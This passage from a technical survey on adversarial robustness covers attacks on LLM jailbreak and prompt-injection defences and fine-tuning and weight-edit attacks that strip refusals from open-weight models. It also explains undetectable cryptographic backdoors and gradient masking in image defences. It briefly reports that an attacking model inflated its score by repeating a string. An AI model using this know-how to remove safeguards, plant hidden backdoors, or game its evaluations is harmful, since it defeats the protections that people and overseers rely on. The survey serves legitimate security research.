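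Automated attacks can also score well without really defeating the defence. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks fails for language models as it did for images, and that the attack has to run inside the training loop. Latent adversarial training does this, but it wasn't among the twelve defences they tested. They also left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Most of the chosen attacks would fail against such systems, but these systems suit only a limited range of tasks.

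### The case for simpler tests

Eight months earlier, Schwinn and colleagues had argued that researchers were testing too many things at once. A typical evaluation combines a broad set of harmful requests, an attack that optimises a stand-in for harm, and a second language model that judges the replies. A new version of the judge can change the robustness figure even if the defended model stays the same. Sheshadri and colleagues had a similar problem when they evaluated latent training. They estimated that in some cases most of the jailbreaks their automated judge counted as successes were false positives.

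Schwinn and colleagues proposed narrower tests, such as whether a prompt can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. They also suggested training a model to reveal a key only when the prompt contains a hidden phrase. Because the phrase is known to exist, any failure to find it would be due to the search method, so this test would measure the method's quality more cleanly than ordinary jailbreak tests can. However, one planted phrase might be harder to find than one of the many prompts that could jailbreak a real model.

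Simple tests may miss real dangers. People, rather than automated attacks, discovered that plain rewordings of a harmful request got past most leading models. Nasr and colleagues compare evaluating language-model defences to computer security, where experts tailor attacks by hand. Researchers can use both planted phrases, which test a search algorithm, and human attackers, who test a defence.

Schwinn and colleagues thought outside researchers were unlikely to break large numbers of language-model defences, as they had with image defences, because the attacks take so much computation and effort. *The Attacker Moves Second* broke many of them within the year, although several of its researchers worked at companies with plenty of computing power.

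### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further, and a few steps on harmful examples are often enough to remove its refusals. This attacker moves across a different loss surface, on which the weights vary instead of the input. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to shape that surface so that harmful fine-tuning would fail. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and has an inner and an outer loop:

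1. In the inner loop, fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure a tamper-resistance loss L_TR on this copy, which is low if the safeguard has survived.
3. In the outer loop, use the gradient of that loss to update the original weights, together with a term L_retain that preserves the model's ordinary abilities.
4. Discard the copy and repeat, 750 times in the main experiments.

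The objective is

min_θ λ_TR · E_attack[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where the λs weight the two terms. An exact gradient would have to pass back through all 64 steps. TAR instead writes attack(θ) as θ + Δ and treats Δ as a constant, much as PGD training treats the altered images as fixed. For images, Danskin's theorem gives some support for this shortcut because attacker and defender use the same loss. Here they use different ones, so the theorem doesn't apply.

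The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An earlier method tried to make the attacker's loss as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the loss exploded for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again, so the attacker recovered. Rewarding the attacked model for spreading its probability over many tokens worked better, and hindered the simulated attack throughout.

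The WMDP benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to approximate knowledge useful in making weapons. Guessing gives 25%. On the biosecurity questions, Llama-3-8B scored 70.5% without a defence and 28.1% with the TAR defence. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model's average rose only to 35.2%, while the best rival method averaged 61.3%. TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 points on average. TAR did less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on an ordinary refusal-trained one.

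### The same attack with another random seed

An average over attacks can hide a single successful run. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original fine-tuning attacks on the released TAR biosecurity model, running each five times with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Those earlier figures lay within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

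Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its activations on harmful text into noise. The original test code never shuffled the fine-tuning data, so every run was identical. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one at two of the learning rates tested.

Switching to a widely used training program, or changing how the learning rate varied over time, also made attacks on TAR more reliable. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's apparent strength to the first few steps of fine-tuning, when the gradients were so large that the weights probably jumped too far and damaged the model. Raising the learning rate more gradually removed most of this disruption, and the loss fell smoothly. TAR had therefore made the harmful weights harder to reach with some settings, but not unreachable.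 The large early gradients resemble an exploding gradient in an image defence, and also the early explosion that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid.

In one version of TAR, some of the biosecurity knowledge was available without any fine-tuning. The model's accuracy on biosecurity questions rose from about 25% to over 45% when the researchers put them in its usual chat format. The developers' next version fixed this, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense, and it scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Tamirisa and colleagues had noted that overwriting a model with noise would make it tamper-resistant but useless, and this version was somewhat closer to that result.

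Qi and colleagues recommend making narrower claims about defences, similar to a safe rating that certifies resistance to common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They quote a claim that TAR resists up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

### Attacks that skip the fine-tuning

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, against two known attacks that need no gradients. One edits the weights directly to suppress refusals, and the other supplies the start of the reply. SEAM trains the model to minimise

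cos( ∇_θ L_harmful, ∇_θ L_harmless )

so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful text should then ruin its general abilities.

On requests from the BeaverTails benchmark, the weight edit raised the share of harmful replies from 2% to 73% with SEAM, from 5% to 26% with TAR, and from 13% to 85% with neither defence. In these figures, the attack counted as successful on a request if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. A single version, chosen in advance using other requests, still reached 58% with SEAM but only 6% with TAR. How well TAR works in general is unclear, because the paper gives TAR's failure rate on another benchmark, HarmBench, as 33% in one table and 77% in another.

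These results don't contradict the original figures, because Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed resistance only to fine-tuning, and Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models to refuse requests rather than to forget weapons knowledge. But they suggest that both defences leave harmful knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can reach it without following the loss surface that the defender reshaped. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper-resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with less effort. To counter the weight edit, Kuo and colleagues added it to the attacks used in training, which lowered success rates by 10% to 20%.

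## Whether computational hardness can hide adversarial examples

The k-winners-take-all defence was meant to hide adversarial examples from attackers rather than remove them, but averaging gradients over nearby points was enough to find them. Hiding could still work if no efficient attacker could find the examples. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classification task for which this holds, assuming that digital signatures are secure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses signatures against the model's user, by planting adversarial examples that only the holder of a secret key can find. Both results are proved, but neither protects a classifier of ordinary photographs.

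### Efficient and unlimited attackers

An attacker with unlimited time can find any adversarial example that exists by trying every permitted change. Cryptographers assume that attackers can run only efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the length of the keys. They call a probability negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n.

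Garg and colleagues define robustness through a game:

1. The defender trains a classifier and draws a fresh test input x with label y.
2. The attacker receives both, may query the classifier and draw further examples, and returns an input x′.
3. The attacker wins if x′ differs from x in at most b bits and the classifier gives it a wrong label.

The classifier may also reject an input, and if it rejects an altered one, the attacker loses. Hardness helps the defender if the best efficient attacker wins much less often than the best attacker with unlimited computation. An earlier paper, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018), gave discouraging evidence for inputs whose parts are statistically independent, with a budget that limits how many parts the attacker can change. In that setting, an efficient attacker can find adversarial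 examples by changing a share of the input that shrinks towards zero as inputs get longer.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a message and whether someone has altered it since. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the signing key sk secret and publishes the verification key vk. Sign(sk, m) turns a message m into a signature σ, and Verify(vk, m, σ) accepts only if σ matches both m and vk.

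A signature scheme that Leslie Lamport published in 1979 shows how this can work for a single bit. It uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. The signer picks two random numbers, s₀ and s₁, and publishes f(s₀) and f(s₁) as the verification key. To sign the bit 1, the signer reveals s₁, and anyone can check it by computing f(s₁). A forger who wants to change the bit to 0 has to find a number that f maps to f(s₀), which requires inverting f.

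In a secure scheme, an efficient forger who holds vk and a signature on one message has a negligible chance of signing a different message. A forger with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

### Signing the input

Garg and colleagues start from any classifier h that mislabels a share α of ordinary inputs, and a much larger share β when an attacker may change b bits. Their first idea was to attach a signature to each input and reject any input whose signature fails. But the learner would then need the verification key as well as the training examples. Allowing such extra information makes the task trivial, because it could include a robust classifier. They therefore gave every example its own keys:

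1. Draw an ordinary input x with its label y.
2. Generate new keys sk and vk, and compute the signature σ = Sign(sk, x).
3. Encode vk with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover vk after someone has changed a fixed share of the bits. Call the result [vk].
4. Release (x, σ, [vk]) with the label y, and keep sk out of it.

The new classifier is

h_n(x, σ, [vk]) = h(x) if Verify(Decode([vk]), x, σ) accepts, and "reject" otherwise

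Without the code, an attacker could generate a new pair of keys, sign an altered image and insert the matching verification key. A crude code would repeat every bit five times and take a majority vote, so an attacker would have to flip three copies to change one bit of the key. Garg and colleagues use a more efficient code, in which replacing the key requires changing a constant fraction of the n bits in [vk].

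They prove that an efficient attacker who stays below that share wins with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited computing power wins with probability at least β by changing only b + ℓ bits, where ℓ is the length of the signature. To keep ℓ small as n grows, they assume that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert.

The proof shows that any efficient attacker who won noticeably more often than α could be used to forge signatures efficiently. The winning inputs would have to contain an altered x with a signature that is valid under the original key, although nobody signed that x. The classifier contains no secret, so the argument holds even if the attacker can read its code.

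Suppose x is a CIFAR-10 image of 24,576 bits, the signature has 256 bits, and [vk] has a million bits, of which the code can correct 5%, or 50,000. An efficient attacker who changes 50,000 bits could replace the whole image and its signature, but still can't get a wrong label except where h was already wrong. If changing 100 bits is enough to fool h, an unlimited attacker needs to change at most 356 bits, but may have to try 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, signatures to find a valid one. The protection evidently doesn't depend on what h has learned about images.

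### How artificial the task is

Every input in this task carries a signature that an honest party made before the attacker touched it. Ordinary software could check such signatures, so the classifier would not need to change. A camera that signed its photographs would protect them against later editing, but it would also sign a photograph of a road sign with misleading stickers on it.

The attacker can also force a rejection by flipping one bit of x. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a traffic-sign reader may have to answer anyway, and give a second construction that never rejects. Each input carries n copies of a signature, which is valid if the label is 1 and invalid if it is 0. The classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An efficient attacker can neither forge a signature nor spoil all n copies within the budget, so its chance of success is negligible. An attacker with unlimited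 computation can forge one signature and turn every 0 into a 1, which makes half of the answers wrong. This task is even further from image recognition, because the validity of the signature is the label.

Garg and colleagues claim only that such tasks exist, and leave open whether anything similar is possible for natural problems such as image classification.

### A signature that unlocks a chosen answer

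Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, which lets it get any application approved by altering the last few bits of the requested amount. (Zhao and colleagues' account of catastrophic overfitting involves something like an accidental backdoor, but without a secret key.)

In the version that uses signatures, the trainer treats each input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y and a string σ. If h is the honest classifier, with answers +1 and −1, the tampered one is

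h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The key holder chooses y, signs (w, y) and writes y and the signature into the input. With a 512-bit signature, this changes at most 513 bits. In a 224 by 224 colour image, these could be the lowest bits of 513 of the 150,528 values, so each of those 513 values would change by at most 1/255.

The construction works for any classifier if one-way functions exist. Its backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only to black-box testers, who can query the model but not inspect it. Reading the weights could reveal the signature check, but it would not help an efficient tester find an input on which h̃ and h differ. Seeing backdoored inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones either. If h is robust, h̃ has an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient attacker without the key can find one, even with gradients.

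Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild a network of threshold units as three copies that take a majority vote. Changing any one weight alters at most one vote, so the derivative of the output with respect to every weight is zero, and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. This protection relies on a zero gradient rather than a computationally hard problem. A user who noticed the three copies could keep one and discard the others.

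### Hiding the backdoor in the weights

Another version allows testers to inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a kind of network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos( 2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) ) )

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and the shifts bᵢ uniformly from 0 to 1, then learns only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-turns. This reverses the sign of every cosine, and therefore of their weighted sum and the model's answer. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81, and after a shift of 3.5, cos(2π × 3.6) is −0.81.

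To detect the tampering, a tester would have to distinguish these gᵢ from ordinary normal draws. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester can do this if certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. They also give a version for one-layer ReLU networks under a different assumption. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover s, so this backdoor is easy to copy.

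Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method always produces robust models, but someone can plant a backdoor in them that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the weights. An efficient procedure that proved the original models robust would have to fail on the backdoored ones, and that failure would reveal the backdoor. So no such procedure can exist for that method.

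Random Fourier features may not meet the first condition. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The same attack must also work on honest networks of this type, because otherwise it would distinguish them from tampered ones. The construction therefore hides the tampering but doesn't make adversarial examples hard to find.

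*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes a backdoor that is both undetectable from the weights and impossible for outsiders to copy. The method works with any training procedure, as long as the trained model then goes through indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program without changing what it computes. Models without a backdoor must be obfuscated too, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes this kind of obfuscation as still impractical.

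### What the broken defences lacked

Xie and colleagues had considered the cost of only one method when they called an attack on their random resizing defence computationally impossible. The proof by Garg and colleagues covers every efficient method, including those nobody has invented, because any that succeeded would also break the signature scheme. That scheme could still turn out to be insecure, but the assumption that it is secure is explicit and doesn't depend on the classifier, so cryptographers can test it separately.

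Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse, for tasks where anyone can efficiently generate examples and check whether a change is within the budget. If efficient attackers succeed noticeably less often than unlimited ones, then finding a permitted change that fools the classifier is a hard puzzle. Many such puzzles can be combined to efficiently generate new ones that almost always have a solution, which efficient algorithms almost never find. An unconditional proof that a defence hides its adversarial examples would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem. The designers of k-winners-take-all and random resizing did not name any hard problem that an attacker would have to solve.

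### Hard-to-find pairs in less artificial networks

Bogdanov and colleagues study networks closer to ones that people might use. The first layer multiplies an input of n whole numbers by a fixed random matrix A, which compresses it to m numbers. This kind of random compression is a standard technique in machine learning. The later layers can compute almost any function that neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much.

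A dishonest trainer chooses a whole-number vector z and draws A so that Az is nearly zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the network M gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, whatever x is. When m is much smaller than n, even a tester with unlimited computing power is unlikely to tell the tampered matrix from an honest one. Under standard assumptions about lattices, efficient attackers who don't know z can't find pairs of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network's output for an ankle boot was much closer to its output for an altered version of the same picture than to its output for a different ankle boot.

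Honest networks of this design also contain such pairs, and no efficient attacker can find them. Here the hardness comes from a natural component, not from an added signature check. But these pairs are the reverse of the usual adversarial examples, because a large change to the input barely affects the output, so the result doesn't show that small changes that cause errors are hard to find.

### Why natural images are different

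A signature check should reject a signed message if even one bit has changed, but an image classifier should give a photograph the same label after a one-bit change. The features that identify a picture as a cat carry no signature, so an attacker can alter them without solving a cryptographic problem. On undefended networks, a few gradient steps are usually enough to change the classifier's label.

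The backdoor constructions wouldn't help a defender either, since they add adversarial examples to a model. The random-feature version is also hard to apply to images. Its secret vector changes the affected values by a root mean square of about 2, but pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the trainer would first have to rescale the images. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adds that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution.

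The known ways to remove an undetectable backdoor without finding it also depend on the task. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) exploits structure in the true labels. For example, if the true function f is linear, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, so a user can compute f(x) by querying the model at two random-looking points, without submitting x itself. No such formula is known for telling cats from dogs. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) addresses the related problem of training a robust classifier efficiently.

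*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves a more general result about classification, in which the attacker can submit any inputs, not just slightly altered ones, and the defender can flag suspicious ones. Every task that can be learned efficiently enough has either an attack that works on all defenders with much less computing power (roughly the square root) or a defence that works against all attackers with similarly limited power. The guarantees can be weak. In one example, the attack ensures only that defenders get 21% of its inputs wrong. The proof doesn't establish which of the two exists for photographs.

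Garg and colleagues suggest looking for proofs of robustness against efficient attackers only, since some trained networks seem to resist attack better than existing proofs can guarantee. For an ordinary image classifier, such a proof would have to show that finding an error near its learned decision boundary is as hard as a problem like forging a digital signature.

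## How evaluators tell hidden gradients from robustness

Nobody has proved that adversarial examples for an ordinary image classifier are computationally hard to find, so evaluators mostly judge defences by attacking them. They compare the results of different attacks, then build a new one for the specific defence, to tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the search was poor. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test using such a tailored attack, yet Florian Tramèr and three colleagues weakened all thirteen that they examined.

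### Five warning signs

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest gradient masking:

- Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can keep improving on its first step, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local peak of the loss.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so knowing more should never hurt.
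- Attacks with an unlimited budget succeed less than 100% of the time. With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture with one of another class.
- Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, although it permits every change that the smaller one did.

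In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, random search should be much weaker than a gradient attack. Following the gradient changes the score by εmn, while moving each pixel up or down at random typically changes it by only εm√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072, so the random change is typically 55 times smaller. The best of 100,000 random tries would achieve about 8% of what the gradient achieves. If random search still does better than a gradient attack, the gradient must be nearly useless.

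Evaluators can show that a robustness claim is impossible without running a new attack, by checking the accuracy reported at a large perturbation budget. One of the thirteen defences, based on error-correcting codes, reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. When pixels run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. A deterministic classifier gives that image only one label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on ten equally common classes. The defenders took these results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

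### A defence that passed all five

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat it as a sufficient test, and Popovic and colleagues looked for a counterexample. They chose parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds fresh random noise to a network's weights or activations each time it runs:

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + αᵢ · η

Here vᵢ is a weight or activation, η is normally distributed noise on the same scale as the surrounding values, and αᵢ is learned during training. The paper that introduced PNI had reported that the method showed none of the five signs.

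Popovic and colleagues added PNI to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes with perturbations of up to 4/255. Noise in the weights raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise (EOT), accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. The same thing happened in all 16 noisy networks they trained, though accuracy fell by only one or two points in the vision transformers.

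The noise made each gradient less accurate, but the attack still worked. PGD still beat FGSM on every network, so the first of the five signs never appeared. The counterexample is slightly incomplete, because Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' report of the five checks and did not repeat them on their own networks. They recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, but concede that even this may miss some masking.

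### Estimating the slope from the loss alone

If the gradient may be misleading, an evaluator can estimate the slope without it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, did this with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method from 1992. At each step, the attack draws random lists v₁, …, v_n of +1s and −1s, one entry per pixel value, and computes

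gᵢ = [ f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ) ] / (2δ) · vᵢ

where f is the right class's lead over its nearest rival and δ is a small distance. It then moves the image against the average of the gᵢ and returns it to within the budget.

For a linear f with weights w, each gᵢ equals (w · vᵢ)vᵢ. Its entry for pixel j is w_j plus terms from all the other pixels. Those terms have random signs, so they largely cancel when many draws are averaged. If all 3,072 weights are equal, averaging 8,192 draws gives the right sign for about 95% of pixels.

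SPSA can also find a slope where the loss is locally flat, if δ is large enough. In the one-pixel classifier with k = 10,000, the computed gradient of the loss at 0.53 was zero. With δ = 0.04, the loss is about 0 at 0.57 and 100 at 0.49, so the two-sided formula gives a slope of −1,250 and the attacker knows to lower the pixel. With δ = 0.01, both points lie on the flat part and the estimate is again zero.

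Uesato and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10, and random resizing from 36% to below 1% on ImageNet. A denoising defence fell from 75% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network stayed at about 47%. (The starting figures differ from the published ones because the researchers standardised the test conditions.)

Defenders also use SPSA, a gradient-free attack, to check for masking. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD for its strongest model. The two attacks reached similar losses on most images, which suggests that the model's gradients were reliable. But gradient-free attacks can also get stuck, as SPSA did on the bumpy loss surface of a model trained with logit squeezing.

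### Averaging over nearby inputs

On a bumpy surface, the gradient at one point may describe only the nearest bump. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, therefore replace the loss with its average over nearby images:

L̃(x) = E_η[ L(x + η) ], where η is normal noise with standard deviation σ

Evaluators draw m nearby images by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, average the gradients there and take an ordinary PGD step. Averaging leaves a steady slope unchanged but multiplies the height of a regular ripple of wavelength λ by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). A ripple of wavelength 2σ shrinks to under 1% of its height, while one of wavelength 10σ keeps 82%. Evaluators must therefore choose σ large enough to flatten the ripples, but not so large that the samples are too unlike the image under attack.

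They tested six defences with σ = 0.05, m = 16 and a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 31.4% to 13.7% for PNI and from 48.2% to 30.7% for k-winners-take-all. The paper's introduction gives the drop in accuracy as up to 20%, but the largest in its results is 28.2 points, for a randomised defence on CIFAR-100.

Unlike EOT, smoothing also works on deterministic defences, because it averages over neighbouring images instead of random draws. With ten PGD steps, PNI kept 49.1% accuracy under EOT alone, 48.7% under smoothing alone and 34.8% under both. Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other, but part of the gain may come from extra samples. The combined attack used 256 gradients per step, while each method alone used 16 in this comparison and up to 32 in other tests.

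Smoothing with so few samples can also make a model look more robust than it is. K-winners-take-all kept about 31% accuracy here, but almost none when the earlier attack averaged over 20,000 nearby points.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein assembled in 2020, applies the same four attacks to every model and needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four fail:

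- APGD-CE is PGD with the usual loss and a step size that adjusts itself.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a loss on the raw scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
- Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradient.

The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, is

−( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the right class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so large scores like those from defensive distillation can't flatten this loss.

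Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than claimed in all but one, often by more than 10 points.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

The thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* had all passed peer review at a leading conference (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS). Tramèr and his colleagues chose papers that clearly illustrated an idea, and took only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same way. They published the results for every defence they selected, rather than only the successful attacks.

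The study reports that almost all of these defences had been tested against adaptive attacks, although according to its own chapters, three of the papers contain no explicit adaptive analysis. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out what attack the new defence required. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for some of the cases.

| Defence | Budget | Original attack | New attack | What went wrong originally |
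|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradient |
| Ensemble Diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | The attack stopped too early |
| Mixup Inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | It averaged finished attacks, not gradients |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% | It did not average over the random draws |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% | It did not average over the random draws |
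| Asymmetrical training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% | The loss did not measure success |

Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. The original evaluation ran PGD for ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A different attack succeeded on the remaining images. It starts from a badly distorted image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original.

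Mixup Inference blends each input with other images and averages the scores. The defenders ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting changes to the input, but an average of failed attacks is seldom much better than any one of them. An attack that averaged the gradients at every step reduced accuracy to 43.9%, about the same as the network's 42.5% under attack without Mixup Inference. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network over 40%. As with thermometer encoding, a weak attack during training probably made adversarial training less effective.

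Asymmetrical training uses one detector per class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The defenders' attack was designed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the scores are 5 for "cat" (the correct class), 3 for "dog" and 1 for "car". Adding 10 to all three raises the attacker's objective from 3 to 13, but the prediction is still "cat". Even a perfect search using this objective could therefore fail to change the prediction. The new attack instead targeted each wrong class in turn and maximised that class's lead over all the others.

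The Odds are Odd detector adds noise to an input and flags the input if its class scores shift in an unusual way. EOT didn't help in the designers' own tests because they combined it with the wrong objective. They used PGD, which finds images on which the network is abnormally confident, and averaging over noise doesn't change that. Tramèr and his colleagues instead altered each image so that its raw scores matched those of a clean image from another class. With EOT added, their attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the images, although its claimed detection rate was 71.4%.

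The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than the ones they replaced. At least one defence still gave some robustness. ME-Net's classifier, which had not used adversarial training, kept about 10% accuracy under attack even without the step that alters the image.

### Why a fixed suite isn't enough

No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and the study concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The designers of a standard attack suite have to choose its loss, how it handles randomness and how many steps it runs before they see the defence. The designer of a new defence may make one of those choices unsuitable by accident, or may keep adjusting the defence until the suite fails.

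Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss the attack reaches. This gap depends on both the model and the attack, so an attack that works on older models may fail on a new design. For example, AutoAttack overstated the accuracy of the multi-resolution "Ensemble everything everywhere" network by about 50 points on CIFAR-10. Talluri also cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. That attack was built for losses in which one term's gradient dominates another's.

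Automatic screening has similar limits. Talluri's tool was right about masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models the tool missed.

A suite of attacks is still a useful minimum, and it gives every model on a leaderboard the same test. After that, the evaluator has to work out what an attack on this particular defence would need and decide when to stop strengthening it. For asymmetrical training, Tramèr and his colleagues stopped when doubling the steps to 200 and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence was also simple, and nothing in it seemed likely to interfere with its gradients. They describe this as grounds for confidence, not proof.

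### The same mistake in privacy research

Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct recognisable faces from a classifier's training data. The attacker has the classifier's weights and an image generator G, and adjusts its input z until the classifier labels G(z) as a chosen person. Some privacy defences interfere with the gradient that guides this search.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that researchers usually test these defences with one fixed attack. Smith et al. changed that attack's loss and made its learning rate ten times larger. One of their losses gives the target person a weight slightly above 1 and everyone else a slightly negative weight. The ordinary loss has a gradient of p − 1 with respect to the target's score, which vanishes as the target's probability p approaches 1, but the altered weights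 leave a gradient of about −0.05.

With the new attack on the FaceScrub dataset, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for the NegLS defence and from 40.1% to 87.3% for Trap-MID. It also rose from 82.3% to 96.9% for the undefended model, so the old attack was weak in general, but it understated the leakage of the two defences far more. The result for NegLS depends on the dataset, since its leakage on CelebA rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

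The scoring can also mislead. The usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions from one adversarially trained model, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of the same pictures. Smith and his colleagues found that more robust models tend to leak more recognisable faces, perhaps because their gradients follow visible features. Moving the decision boundary may therefore reduce privacy, an effect that the weaker tests had partly concealed.

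### What a certificate settles

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the prediction. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and a certificate gives a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If the upper and lower bounds on a model's robust accuracy are close, they closely determine the true value, regardless of the model's gradient. If they are far apart, the model may be vulnerable or the proof may be too cautious. Uesato and colleagues describe the usual approach to such proofs, which replaces the attacker's problem with a relaxed version that a computer can solve exactly. The model is then trained to bring the relaxed answer close to the real one.

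Randomised smoothing is a certified method that adds normal noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. If each noisy copy receives the winning label with probability at least p > ½, no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

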